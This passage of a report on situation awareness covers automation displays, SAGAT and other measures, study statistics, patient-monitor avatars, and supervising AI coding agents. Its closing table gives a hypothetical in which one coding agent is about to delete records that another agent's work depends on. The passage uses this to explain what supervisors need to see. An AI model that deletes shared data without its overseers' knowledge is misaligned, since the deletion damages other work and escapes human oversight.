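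Showing the consequences of each option works well when the operator is choosing between a few known ones. It also follows the principle of showing Level 3 information directly, since the operator can see what would happen without being told what to do. Critiquing is more useful when the operator has to devise a plan that the software may not account for. The operator needs time to plan first, and too many critiques will add to alert fatigue.

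Operators who anchor on software's advice may still do better overall by following it if the software is right far more often than they are, even though they rarely catch its mistakes. In that case, the designer should not rely on them as a check on the software. If the operator's review is meant to be a safeguard, the operator should form at least a preliminary judgement before seeing the recommendation.

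### Auditing a partly automated car

Endsley applied the automation principles to the Tesla Model S in a preliminary study of everyday driving, published in 2017. The car's Autopilot could steer and control speed, but the driver had to supervise it and be ready to take over.

Endsley found a lack of information about how Autopilot was functioning, among other problems. Without this information, a driver may be unable to answer the questions that *Autonomous Horizons* lists as necessary for supervising automation. These are whether the system is working, whether it is getting good data, whether it is within the conditions it can handle and whether its actions will achieve the goal.

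When a car approaches a sharp bend with worn lane markings, an icon showing that automatic steering is on answers only the first question. To answer the second, the display would have to show whether the car can still detect the markings. For the third, it would need to warn that the bend may be too sharp for the system, and for the last, it could draw the car's planned path. If automatic steering then switched off, a small change in the icon would be a poor signal, because the driver has to notice it and start steering within a second or two. Much of this information would also be useless if the driver had to look down for it just as the car entered the bend.

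Endsley found that Autopilot made drivers' situation awareness more variable. It sometimes improved because drivers were freer to look around, and sometimes got worse because of complacency, low engagement and limited information about what Autopilot was doing.

This helps to explain the results of a survey of Tesla drivers by Nordhoff and colleagues (2023), which Endsley cites. Of the drivers, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported being more complacent. In addition, 21% reported relying on it too much, and 15% reported mind-wandering and driving while tired. Endsley considers the belief in better awareness to be at odds with the reported complacency. But the 46% and the 45% could be entirely different drivers, since together they make up less than 100%.

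A driver could truthfully report both daydreaming and better awareness overall if, for example, they saw more of the surrounding traffic for 50 minutes and then daydreamed for ten. Their safety would still depend on what happened in those ten minutes. People are also poor judges of their own awareness, so a driver may not realise when to pay closer attention.

Research on other partly automated cars doesn't settle how common this is. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that partial automation made drivers look away from the road much more often, and some found that it left mental workload about the same as in manual driving.

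### Does more automation always cost awareness?

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. It ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated the correlation between that ranking and the results, on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive correlation means the outcome measure rose with automation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with automation |
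|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

On average, more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at taking over. Christopher Wickens compares this to trees, which fall harder the taller they are. Awareness fell in five experiments, didn't change reliably in four and rose in two, so the effect on awareness is less consistent than the average implies.

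The trade-off was strongest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation between the level of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. This supports Endsley's preference for automating information, but only two of those experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure. The pooled results also don't support choosing a middle level of automation as a general rule, because each increase seemed to add some risk.

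All but four of the experiments tested students, but there is some evidence from professionals. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), 12 professional pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when it was partly automated than when it was fully automated.

However, Greg Jamieson, who helped test the ecological displays at Halden, and Gyrd Skraaning questioned whether the laboratory results would carry over to realistic control-room work. When they later looked for the trade-off there, they did not find it. David Kaber, who had helped Endsley define the ten levels, later criticised models of this kind, and Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of the criticism. They argued that models based on how one person processes information may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that researchers should study the problems that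 designers of real workplaces face.

In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the trade-off model against Kaber. He argued that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others could address some of the concerns about its use in design. This argument does not show whether the model's predictions hold in a real control room.

Laboratory results might not hold for trained crews, who have colleagues, procedures and other instruments to help them notice a failure, while a student in an experiment may have only one screen. But a realistic study can also miss a true effect if it includes few crews or if the automation never fails badly enough to test them. The laboratory evidence gives designers good reason to test what happens when the automation fails, but it isn't strong enough to predict the result from the level of automation alone.

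### Whether transparency helps

There is only weak evidence that showing operators what the automation is doing helps them stay aware, even though they may lose awareness because they can't see this. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed tests of the best-known model of automation transparency, Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency, which American military researchers developed to help people work with software agents.

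Greater transparency sometimes improved performance and trust, but its effects on workload were mostly weak. For situation awareness, which the model is named after, one study found small improvements on some measures, another found no effect, and three other publications reported no results. Skraaning and colleagues also found that designers had put different information into displays meant to represent the same level of transparency, so it is hard to say what the studies tested.

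The word "transparent" causes part of the confusion. In some branches of engineering, it describes technology that works so smoothly that users don't notice it. Skraaning and colleagues argue that Boeing's designers intentionally followed this meaning with MCAS, an automatic function on the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down. They link that choice to the 737 MAX accidents. The case is a strong argument against hiding a function that pilots may have to counteract, but it doesn't show how much detail a display should include.

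An experiment for the US Army, reported in November 2025, suggests that too much detail can do harm. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had 24 Army aviators work on four computer tasks at once. Automation could take over a task when software estimated that the aviator's workload warranted it. The display showed the automation's state and reasons in some sessions but not others, and the handoff was either voluntary or forced. Each aviator completed all four combinations.

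The transparent displays increased workload. Comprehension and projection were better with the opaque displays, the opposite of what a designer following Endsley's principles would expect. Voluntary handoffs helped aviators keep track of the situation when control changed hands. Handoff method explained 58% of the variation in the relevant measure of awareness, compared with 29% for transparency. Voluntary handoffs also improved trust, while transparency made no reliable difference to it.

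The best combination was an opaque display with voluntary handoffs. Vogl and colleagues recommend it as the default for demanding Army flights, with transparency available on demand or in selected phases.

The result for handoffs supports Endsley's principle of keeping the operator in control. The result for transparency is harder to generalise because the aviators did standard laboratory tasks instead of flying, and the study tested one transparent display. That display added material to read while they were already busy. A display that replaced several readings with one useful prediction might have reduced their workload.

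The study also does not justify hiding the automation's mode or next action, which an operator may need at any moment. The reasons behind an action can often wait, so a sensible starting point is to keep the mode and next action in view and let the operator open the reasons when there is time. The design team should then make the automation fail in a simulator while the operator is busy with something else, and time the takeover.

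## Measuring whether a design improves situation awareness

Timing a takeover shows how quickly an operator responds to a failure, but not what the operator knew just before it. An evaluator has to ask the operator about that, using questions drawn from the GDTA.

### From requirements to questions

Each SA requirement becomes a question, and the correct answer depends on the state of the simulation when the evaluator asks that question. In the earlier example of an aircraft cleared to climb to 12,000 feet, suppose the evaluator stops the simulation when the aircraft is at 11,400 feet and climbing at 2,000 feet per minute.

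| Level | Question | Correct answer | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is your altitude? | 11,400 feet | 11,300 to 11,500 |
| 2 | How far are you from your assigned altitude? | 600 feet below | 500 to 700 below |
| 3 | If you keep climbing at this rate, what will your altitude be in 30 seconds? | 12,400 feet | 12,200 to 12,600 |

The question needs careful wording. If it omitted "if you keep climbing at this rate", a pilot who intended to level off at 12,000 feet could sensibly give that altitude, and the evaluator would mark the answer wrong.

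The last column shows the tolerance bands. Marking answers right or wrong is simpler than analysing the size of every error, but the score then depends on the width of the band. A pilot who answers 11,320 feet passes with a band of 100 feet either way but fails with a band of 50. The evaluator should set the band before seeing any answers, based on how large an error would change a decision.

In *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) advise military testers to compare a system that is supposed to improve awareness with the system it replaces. They also note that testers can reuse an existing GDTA for some jobs.

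### Freezing the simulation with SAGAT

*Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995) collects papers from a conference on the subject, including Endsley's instructions for using the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT).

Participants first practise answering the questions, usually in three to five trial freezes. The evaluator tells them to do their task as they normally would and to treat the questions as secondary.

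The evaluator then freezes the simulation at random times, because participants would soon recognise a pattern and prepare for it. The first freeze should come at least three to five minutes into a session, so that participants have time to build a picture of the situation, and freezes should be at least a minute apart. Some freezes will fall in quiet periods, which gives a fair sample of the job and lets the evaluator analyse quiet and busy periods separately.

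At each freeze, the displays go blank and everyone in the simulation answers questions at the same time without talking. After a fixed period of up to about two minutes, the simulation resumes, even if people haven't finished.

Evaluators rarely have time to ask every question, so they draw questions at random from the whole list. If an evaluator testing a new fuel display asked only about fuel, participants would watch the fuel and neglect the weather, and the apparent gain in awareness would only be a shift of attention. The evaluator can ask about fuel at every freeze as long as random questions on other subjects are included. Participants should also answer questions that seem irrelevant, since they may think a question about nearby traffic is irrelevant only because they have missed an aircraft.

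The simulator records the true values. When these don't include the answer to a Level 2 or 3 question, an experienced observer with access to all the information decides the correct answer. Unanswered questions count as wrong, and Endsley encourages participants to guess, because operators also fill gaps with experience when they make real decisions.

A low score shows that operators lacked a piece of information, but not why. Charles Billings, in the same volume, separates the awareness an operator has from the awareness a perfect observer could get from the available information. To apply this distinction, an evaluator can give a second expert unlimited time to answer the same questions from the frozen displays. If that expert can't answer them either, the display lacks the information or presents it in an unusable form. Otherwise, the problem is more likely to be the layout, the workload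 or the operators' training.

### Questions during the task, self-ratings and performance

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the task running and the displays visible. An alert signals that a question is waiting, operators accept it when they have time, and the evaluator measures how long a correct answer takes. An operator who knows the fuel quantity, or exactly where to find it, will answer sooner than one who has to search.

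SPAM avoids freezing the simulation but still needs a GDTA, and answering its questions adds to the operator's workload. It also can't show whether the operator already knew the answer or looked it up only because they were asked. Since busy operators can put questions off, it collects fewer answers when awareness is most likely to fail.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is much easier to administer. After a session, operators rate their understanding, the demands on their attention (demand) and the attention they had available (supply). The usual score is understanding − (demand − supply). An operator who rates understanding at 15, demand at 10 and supply at 12 scores 17. If demand rises to 16 in a busier session and the other ratings stay the same, the score drops to 11, even though the operator's understanding rating has not changed. Critics therefore say that SART largely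 measures workload.

SART needs no task analysis and takes a few minutes, so testers can use it in almost any job. But operators rate their own awareness, and they can't report gaps they don't know about. The Portland captain might well have rated his awareness highly until the first engine failed.

Evaluators can also infer awareness from performance, such as how many targets an operator finds. This doesn't interrupt the operator, and simulators often record the data anyway, but it can't separate awareness from skill, habit or luck. *The validity of situation awareness for performance* (Bakdash et al., 2021) pooled 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between measured awareness and performance, which means awareness accounted for about 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for a single result ran from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome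 of situation awareness* (2026), which pooled 87 studies, describes the association as moderate.

Given these figures, measuring only awareness is also risky, because a design can raise SAGAT scores without making people noticeably better at the job. The link between awareness and performance is probably weak partly because the measures are poorly matched. A pilot's awareness of distant weather, for example, has little to do with how well they hold an altitude. A team should decide beforehand which decision each awareness requirement ought to improve, then measure both the awareness and the decision.

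Testers can rarely freeze a live military exercise, so Green and colleagues propose using the reports that soldiers already send. If a sensor operator has to report on 50 known items, testers can count the reports that arrive and measure how accurate they are and how long they take. They stress that nobody has validated this approach. It would also miss anything an operator noticed but didn't report.

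### How large an improvement a study can show

Suppose 12 people use a new display and the evaluator freezes the simulation six times for each. One question comes up at every freeze, which gives 72 answers, and 60% are correct. If the answers are independent, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 72) = 0.113, or about 11 points

But some people are better informed than others, so one person's answers tend to be similar. If those answers correlate at 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.5. The margin of error becomes 11.3 × √1.5, or about 14 points, the same as if the study had only 48 independent answers.

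That margin applies to one display. A comparison of two displays has more uncertainty, because both scores contain error.

| What the evaluator estimates | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Score for one display, independent answers | 11 points |
| Score for one display, answers correlated at 0.1 | 14 points |
| Difference between displays, 12 different people on each | 20 points |
| Difference between displays, same 12 people on both | 15 points |

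The last row assumes that each participant's standing relative to the others is the same with both displays. It also requires half the participants to start with each display, so that practice doesn't favour one.

With separate groups, the study can reliably detect only a very large improvement. If the new display truly raised the score from 60% to 80%, the study would miss the improvement about four times in ten. The score would have to rise to about 85% for the study to detect the improvement eight times in ten. An improvement from 60% to 70% could matter a great deal in a cockpit, but this study would usually find no significant difference.

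Asking a random subset of the questions at each freeze widens the margin of error further. If each freeze includes a third of the list, 72 freezes produce about 24 answers to each question, and the margin for a single display is about 20 percentage points. Endsley's guideline of 30 to 60 answers per question for each design implies margins of 18 to 12 points even if the answers are independent, so it is adequate only for detecting large effects.

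Combining several questions into one score gives more data, but a loss on weather questions can cancel out a gain on fuel questions. If the evaluator tests 20 questions separately and the designs don't really differ, one question will on average look significant by chance. The evaluator can limit both problems by naming, before the study, the few questions that the redesign should affect.

Researchers often treat repeated answers as independent. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues re-examined 38 papers on awareness and performance and found this mistake in ten (*Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, 2020).

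### What the meta-analyses found

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared SAGAT with SPAM. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, reports the main results of that comparison. SAGAT detected a difference that researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, compared with 64% for SPAM. In the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, its detection rate was 94%. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload, but none of 11 found this for SAGAT.

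The gap between 85.5% and 64% is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the studies didn't use both methods. The expected differences may have been larger in the SAGAT studies. The 94% is also less impressive than it appears, because "as intended" included having an adequate sample, and differences are easier to detect with larger samples.

Endsley also reported average correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. Bakdash and colleagues objected that these averages included only results that were statistically significant or nearly so. When they included all 241 results from the 38 papers, the overall average fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

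They also criticised a score that gave a paper full marks for predicting performance if at least one of its results was significant. A typical paper had 24 participants and three results. With a true correlation of 0.29, each result has a 41% chance of being significant, so three independent results have a 79% chance (1 − 0.59³) of including at least one that is significant. If awareness were unrelated to performance, that chance would still be 14%, and it would grow with every extra measure.

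Endsley took this approach because not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. That is true, but researchers have to judge relevance from the task, because judging it from the result makes the hypothesis almost impossible to disprove. The lower correlation is therefore the one to use. Using it doesn't change the finding that SPAM disturbs people more often, which is a good reason to prefer SAGAT whenever the task can be paused.

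Self-ratings are a worse measure. Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a 2020 meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very poor correlation between people's ratings of their awareness and objective measures of it. People get little feedback on what they missed, and a bad picture of the situation often does no harm, so they don't learn that it was bad.

A good SART score is therefore no evidence that a display improved awareness. Confidence is still worth measuring alongside SAGAT, because an operator who is wrong and confident has no reason to look again. After each answer, the evaluator can ask how sure the operator is.

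### The dispute over SAGAT's validity

Billings argued that situation awareness can't be measured because it is an abstraction, but he accepted that investigators can evaluate what an operator knows about the relevant parts of a situation. A designer needs little more than that. For example, whether a crew knows how long its fuel will last is a factual question, whatever researchers call that knowledge.

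A more practical objection is that freezes disturb the task. Endsley tested this with six former fighter pilots, who flew 90 simulated missions against four computer-controlled aircraft. In a third of the missions, the pilots knew there would be no freeze. In another third, they expected that there might be a freeze but none happened, and in the rest they expected one and it happened. The pilots shot down almost the same number of aircraft in all three conditions. They were shot down slightly more often when they expected a freeze that didn't happen, but the difference wasn't significant.

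The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, because it had only 30 missions per condition and its statistical test treated all 90 as independent although they came from six people. The absence of harm in 11 studies is more reassuring, but unchanged performance doesn't prove unchanged awareness. Nadine Sarter and David Woods pointed out that a question may remind people of something and change what they attend to afterwards. As a precaution, Endsley suggests running half the sessions without freezes, which would reveal an effect on performance but not a change in attention. Comparing answers at the first freeze with later answers to the same question would give some indication of whether attention had changed.

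Critics also say that SAGAT rewards memory, because people answer its questions while the displays are blank. Endsley replies that people can report on the situation for five or six minutes after a freeze without their memory fading, and the 2021 meta-analysis found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory. This evidence answers the charge that SAGAT is merely a memory test, but it doesn't fully address a designer's concern that a good display saves people from memorising numbers. A pilot who can see the fuel quantity at any moment may not bother to remember it, and so could score lower with the better display.

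Questions about meaning and trends reduce this problem. The Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI), a version of SAGAT for nuclear plants, covers 35 readings, such as the water level in one vessel. Operators report how each reading has changed recently, how it compares with normal and how they expect it to change in the next few minutes. They choose from answers such as "increase", "same" and "decrease", so they don't need exact numbers. The scoring also counts false alarms, so people can't do well by reporting a change every time. In a test of six people, scores largely matched the researchers' earlier ranking of their competence.

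The choice of questions is harder to defend. Experts decide what to ask and often which answers count as correct, and a design team that writes its own test will tend to ask about what its display shows. Drawing questions at random from the full GDTA prevents the team from choosing only those that favor its design, but the questions still won't cover requirements that the analysis missed. It would be better if people outside the design team wrote the questions and the test included events that the designers hadn't seen. *Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends SAGAT as current best practice but asks researchers to publish their questions so that others can judge whether they were fair.

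## What evaluations of SA-oriented interfaces have found

A conventional patient monitor shows an anaesthetist each measurement separately, in numbers and waveforms. Visual Patient, which David Tscholl and colleagues developed at University Hospital Zurich, combines 11 vital signs in an animated avatar. The avatar's skin turns purple when the patient is short of oxygen, its body pulses with the heartbeat, and ice crystals appear on it when the patient is cold. The developers designed it to support situation awareness and have since tried it with anaesthesia staff, intensive-care staff and hospital patients.

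### Gains in awareness

In the first comparison, published in 2018, 32 anaesthesia doctors and nurses watched short recordings of the avatar and a conventional monitor, then tried to recall the state of each vital sign. *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology*, a review by the avatar's developers, reports that participants recalled more than twice as many vital signs with the avatar after three seconds and almost twice as many after ten. They also rated three seconds with the avatar as less work than ten seconds with the conventional monitor.

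The avatar still had an advantage under some harder conditions, including a trial in which 38 people did mental arithmetic while they watched. In another trial, 30 people kept their eyes on a cartoon cat with the monitor 45 degrees to one side, and 28 of them did better with the avatar.

The avatar's advantage shrank when people had longer to look. Staff who watched six patients at once for ten seconds recalled a median of 11 vital signs with the avatar and seven without it, but after 30 seconds there was no significant difference. In *Avatar-based patient monitoring improves information transfer, diagnostic confidence and reduces perceived workload*, Bergauer, Braun and colleagues (2023) showed an intensive-care version to 25 nurses and 25 doctors for 15 seconds at a time. Participants got 1.25 times as many items right with the avatar, but only 1.1 times as many vital signs. The rest of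 the gain came from questions about tubes, lines and sensors, which the avatar draws where they attach to the body. The size of the gain on those questions is unclear, because the paper gives the same ratio and margin of error for it as for people's confidence, and one of the two is probably a mistake.

Anaesthetists usually look at the monitor for one or two seconds at a time, so the shortest trials resemble a single glance. But during an operation anaesthetists glance at it repeatedly, and they can look for longer when something seems wrong. A display that doubles what people take in at one glance may add much less over several minutes.

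The test format also suits the avatar, which sorts each vital sign into too low, normal or too high before drawing it. Participants answered in those same categories. With the conventional monitor, they first had to read a number and compare it with a limit. Endsley recommends that displays do this comparison for the user, so the gain is real, but it may have little to do with the animated figure. A plainer display that printed "low" or "high" beside each number might have helped nearly as much, but the trials did not include one.

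In *Using a Wearable-Based Animated Patient Avatar to Improve Patients' Perception*, Köhler, Ebensperger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 67 patients on hospital wards to see either an avatar or conventional readings, in a format meant for a wearable device. The median score was 67% with the avatar and 46% without it. Scores improved for heart rhythm, oxygen and temperature, but not significantly for heart rate, breathing rate or blood pressure. Köhler and colleagues suggest that changes in skin colour are easy to see on a small screen but the moving heart and lungs are not. The avatar group was also younger (a median of 36 years, compared with 45), and younger people scored higher, but the avatar still did better when the researchers analysed older and younger patients separately.

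All these recall tests measure Level 1 SA, or at most a simple kind of Level 2. A planned trial, described in *Evaluation of visual patient predictive for enhancing level 3 situation awareness* (Hunn, Bruns and colleagues, 2025), deals with Level 3. It will test a version of Visual Patient in which software predicts changes in vital signs and draws them with dashed lines. The main measure will be the share of actual changes that clinicians predict. A clinician who predicted every possible change would score perfectly on this, so the secondary measure, how many predictions were correct, will matter just as much.

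An aviation experiment on sharing information between pilots and controllers began with two pilot-controller pairs and eventually grew to six. In *The Effects of Shared Information on Pilot-Controller Situation Awareness and Re-Route Negotiation*, Farley, Hansman and colleagues (1999) put each pair through three ten-minute scenarios twice, once with weather visible only to the pilot and traffic only to the controller, and once with both visible to both. The researchers staged hazards that called for action, such as an aircraft on a conflicting path, and counted a person as aware if they responded.

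Pilots responded to 56% of the traffic hazards with shared displays and to none without them. Controllers responded to 94% of the weather hazards with the displays, up from 50%. Workload did not change consistently.

The pilots' score of zero is unsurprising because they had no traffic display. The controllers scored 50% without a weather display by working out where the storms were from pilots' reports and aircraft paths. When the researchers asked them to draw the storms on a blank map, their accuracy varied widely, even for the same controller on different runs. The pilots' 56% excludes some traffic hazards that they may have noticed, because the controller dealt with the conflict before they had a chance to respond. The researchers labelled the pilots' results in these cases "ambiguous".

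### Gains in performance

After its recall tests, the Zurich group used staged emergencies in a randomised study published in 2021. *User Perceptions of Different Vital Signs Monitor Modalities During High-Fidelity Simulation* reports that 104 care providers from one hospital took part, in 52 teams. Each team handled ten-minute emergencies with the conventional monitor, the avatar, or both side by side. The researchers used video to time how soon each team performed the critical tasks.

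They expressed the results as hazard ratios, in which a figure above 1 means that teams completed tasks sooner than with the conventional monitor.

| Outcome | Display | Hazard ratio | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out critical tasks | Avatar alone | 0.98 | 0.83 to 1.15 |
| Carrying out critical tasks | Both side by side | 1.13 | 0.96 to 1.33 |
| Saying the correct cause aloud | Avatar alone | 1.78 | 1.13 to 2.81 |

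The researchers had decided beforehand that a display with a ratio above 0.9 would count as no worse than the conventional monitor. The side-by-side display met that threshold but was not significantly better. The result for the avatar alone was inconclusive, since the avatar could have slowed teams down or sped them up.

Teams did name the correct cause sooner with the avatar, which is some evidence of better comprehension. This didn't clearly lead to faster treatment, possibly because emergency treatment, such as giving oxygen, often begins before anyone knows the cause. The reduction in workload seen in the recall trials also disappeared, and people rated the avatar as less usable than the monitor they knew. They had used that monitor for years but had very little practice with the avatar, so a later test with experienced avatar users might show better results for it.

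The same group reports a much larger effect for another of its displays, Visual Clot, which shows the results of a blood-clotting test as an animated clot. Sixty doctors at two centres used the results to choose treatments. The median doctor made the correct decision every time with Visual Clot but 44% of the time with the standard presentation, and decisions were almost 19 seconds faster with Visual Clot. This task probably favoured a redesign more than an emergency would, because the doctors had one result to interpret and one decision to make, and the display nearly showed them the answer.

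In the experiment by Farley and colleagues, aircraft came too close together five times in 36 runs, all without the shared displays. If the displays made no difference and the events were independent, that would happen about once in 32 times (½⁵). But the events may not have been independent, because the same controller or difficult scenario could have produced several of them. The controllers were also working an unfamiliar sector without their usual conflict alarm or assistant. Even so, this result measures safety rather than memory, and safety was better with the displays, as awareness was.

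A plausible explanation for the change is that controllers who couldn't see the storms mostly granted whatever route a pilot asked for. Pilots asked for routes that suited their own aircraft, so traffic became disorderly and controllers had to resolve one urgent conflict after another. With the weather on their screens, controllers could plan ahead. They also volunteered more weather advice to pilots.

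*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* found no such agreement between awareness and performance. Its designers used one GDTA to plan both a tablet interface and the SAGAT questions for testing it. Thirty-one people then used the tablet to help 20 simulated robots find a target, marking hazardous areas that the robots couldn't detect. Everyone used the same interface, so the study compares each person's first attempt with their second. The performance measure was the distance from the centre of the working robots to the target.

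| Type of hazard | Median distance, first attempt | Median distance, second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearing at random | 7.8 m | 2.5 m | Better |
| Moving | 2.4 m | 9.5 m | Worse |
| Spreading | 18.3 m | 11.9 m | Not significant |

Overall SAGAT scores didn't change significantly. The paper concludes that people could learn the interface, but the results for moving hazards count against this.

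On the second attempt, people with higher SAGAT scores tended to get the robots closer to the target (correlation with distance −0.61). The researchers focused on that attempt partly because it had more significant correlations, so this figure probably overstates the relationship. They also report a correlation of −0.51 between SAGAT scores and self-ratings, which they interpret as agreement, but if the minus sign is correct, people with higher scores tended to rate their own awareness lower.

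The paper also recounts an earlier case in which a new fighter aircraft improved pilots' awareness, but their missions still went worse than they should have because the pilots had not fully adapted their tactics to what they could now see. An evaluation soon after people receive a display can therefore miss a benefit that appears only when they change how they work.

### Outcomes in hospitals

Philips sells a version of the avatar as an add-on to its patient monitors. In its launch announcement, Philips (2023) put the results of the recall trials under the heading "Proven results in the real-world setting". The participants in those trials were clinicians, but they were watching recorded scenarios and had no patient to look after.

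Hospitals in Zurich, Bonn, Heidelberg and New York now use it. University Hospital Zurich reports that after three months, more than half of the staff who answered a survey said it had already helped them in some situations. This is an encouraging sign that staff accept the technology, but they can't know what they would have noticed without it. The American Society of Anesthesiologists said in a brief last updated in May 2024 that the technology's value in real clinical settings still needed study.

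That study is now under way. *Effects of Philips Visual Patient Avatar on vital sign deviations*, a protocol from May 2026, describes a plan to compare operations before and after hospitals in Zurich and New York introduced the avatar. The main measure is the number of minutes per hour that a patient's vital signs are outside set limits. The researchers will also count alarms and time the responses to them. When they submitted the protocol, they had finished collecting data in Zurich but had not analysed any.

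The results will be more informative about everyday use than another recall test would be. They will not prove that the avatar caused any change, because staff, patients and procedures also change over time, a limitation noted in the protocol. The study will not measure complications or deaths, and there is reason not to assume that these would improve. Another group's operating-theatre display, described in the developers' review, arranged information on a diagram of the patient's organs. Its use was associated with better care during operations but not with better results for patients afterwards.

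### Whether the studies test the method

None of these experiments shows that SAOD produces better interfaces than another careful design process. The Zurich developers cited Endsley's principles, but Tscholl got the idea from a cockpit display that draws the landscape as a pilot would see it on a clear day. Their first draft also drew on Wittgenstein's theory of pictures and a NASA paper on organising information. They then showed three successive versions to 150 anaesthesia staff and corrected what people misread. For instance, several people thought the bright blue skin used for low oxygen meant the patient was cold, a problem any team would have found by testing its drafts.

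The pilot and controller experiment did start from two GDTAs. *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Shared Information* (Farley, 1999) describes comparing them as the step before designing the scenarios. The GDTAs helped the team decide what information to share and where the pilot's and controller's goals would clash, and they explain why granting pilots' requests led to trouble. But the displays were a weather radar image and a traffic map, and controllers were already complaining about their weather information. The experiment mainly shows that pilots and controllers are more aware of storms and aircraft when their displays show them.

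The experiment would have tested the analysis better if it had displayed how much time pilots had to comply with a clearance. That need had emerged from the GDTAs, whereas designers could have thought of a weather map without one.

The swarm study followed the method most closely, from goals to requirements to questions, but it tested only one interface, so it can't show what the goal-directed task analysis (GDTA) contributed. Humphrey's displays for people working with robots can't isolate the GDTA's contribution either, because they came from a GDTA combined with a cognitive work analysis.

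A direct test would give the same design problem to teams using different methods. It would need many teams, because some designers are simply better than others. Suppose SAOD raises operators' scores by an average of 10 points, and designs by different teams using the same method vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. With one team per method, two designs would differ by more than 10 points almost half the time even if the methods were equally good. To detect the improvement eight times in ten, researchers would need this many teams for each method:

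2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 ÷ 10)² ≈ 16

Few organisations would pay 32 teams to design the same control room, though student teams and a smaller problem would make it affordable.

A cheaper experiment would test only the analysis. A design team would record which features it included only because of the GDTA, then build the interface with and without them and have operators use both versions. People outside the team would have to write the test questions. If the extra features improved neither awareness nor decisions, the interviews would not have been worth doing for that interface.

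### How strong the record is

Most of the evaluators had a stake in the result. Hunn and colleagues disclose that Tscholl and Christoph Nöthiger receive royalties from the avatar, that the University of Zurich has licensed its predictive version to Philips, and that several of the researchers have received research funding or lecture fees from the company. They add that Philips had no part in designing the study. Bilotta (2025), from a university in Rome, reviewed 14 avatar studies from five European hospitals, but this outside review doesn't make up for the lack of outside experiments. Farley credits Endsley and John Hansman with conceiving the aviation study, which NASA helped to fund. Endsley was promoting a method and a consultancy, though she had no display to sell.

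| Study | Users and comparison | Awareness | Performance | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First avatar trial, 2018 | 32 anaesthesia staff; conventional monitor | More than twice as many signs recalled after 3 seconds | Not measured | Developers |
| Staged emergencies, 2021 | 52 anaesthesia teams; conventional monitor | Correct cause named sooner | No clear change | Developers |
| Bergauer and colleagues | 50 intensive-care staff; conventional monitor | 1.1 times as many vital signs correct | Not measured | Developers and partner hospitals |
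| Köhler and colleagues | 67 ward patients; conventional readings | 67% correct, compared with 46% | Not measured | Developers and partner hospitals |
| Visual Clot | 60 doctors; standard test results | Not measured separately | 100% correct decisions, compared with 44% | Developers |
| Farley and colleagues | 6 pilot–controller pairs; no shared displays | Large gains on traffic and weather | No losses of separation, compared with five | MIT and Endsley's consultancy |
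| *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* | 31 people; no other interface | No overall change between attempts | Better, worse or unchanged, depending on the hazard | The framework's designers |

Good evidence shows that people take in more at a glance when a display interprets the data for them. The developers have repeated that result in several hospitals, and it would be surprising if it were false. The evidence for better performance is much weaker. It consists mainly of one large effect on a narrow decision and five near misses in a small simulation, while an emergency study found that treatment was no faster.

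A team can reasonably adopt the design principles on this evidence, because they are inexpensive and easy to test on a prototype. The case for paying for a full GDTA still depends on the argument that interviews uncover needs that existing displays don't meet.

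## Analysing what a supervisor of AI agents needs to know

Interviews are most useful for jobs whose displays are new and still easy to change, such as supervising AI agents. A software developer can now give several coding agents a task each, work on something else, and come back to read their summaries. An analyst would want to find out what the developer needs to know that the summaries leave out.

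### Taskwork, agent and teamwork awareness

In *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), Endsley divides the situation awareness (SA) people need when working with AI into three kinds. Taskwork SA is awareness of the work and the world it affects. Agent SA is awareness of the AI, which a person needs to oversee it. Teamwork SA is awareness of how people and AI systems are dividing and coordinating the work.

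The table uses these headings to sort the information that *Ironies of artificial intelligence* recommends making visible, along with some items from slides Endsley presented in 2018.

| Kind | What it includes | Example for coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Taskwork SA | The state of the work and its surroundings, what that state means, what will happen next | Which customer records the software still uses |
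| Agent SA | What the AI has perceived and how it interprets it, its mode, how well it is performing, whether it can handle present and coming situations, its next actions | One agent is about to delete some records |
| Teamwork SA | Goals, who has which task, plans, how each task affects the others | Another agent's work depends on those records |

Separating taskwork SA from agent SA is useful because, as in the refund example, an agent's picture of the work can be wrong.

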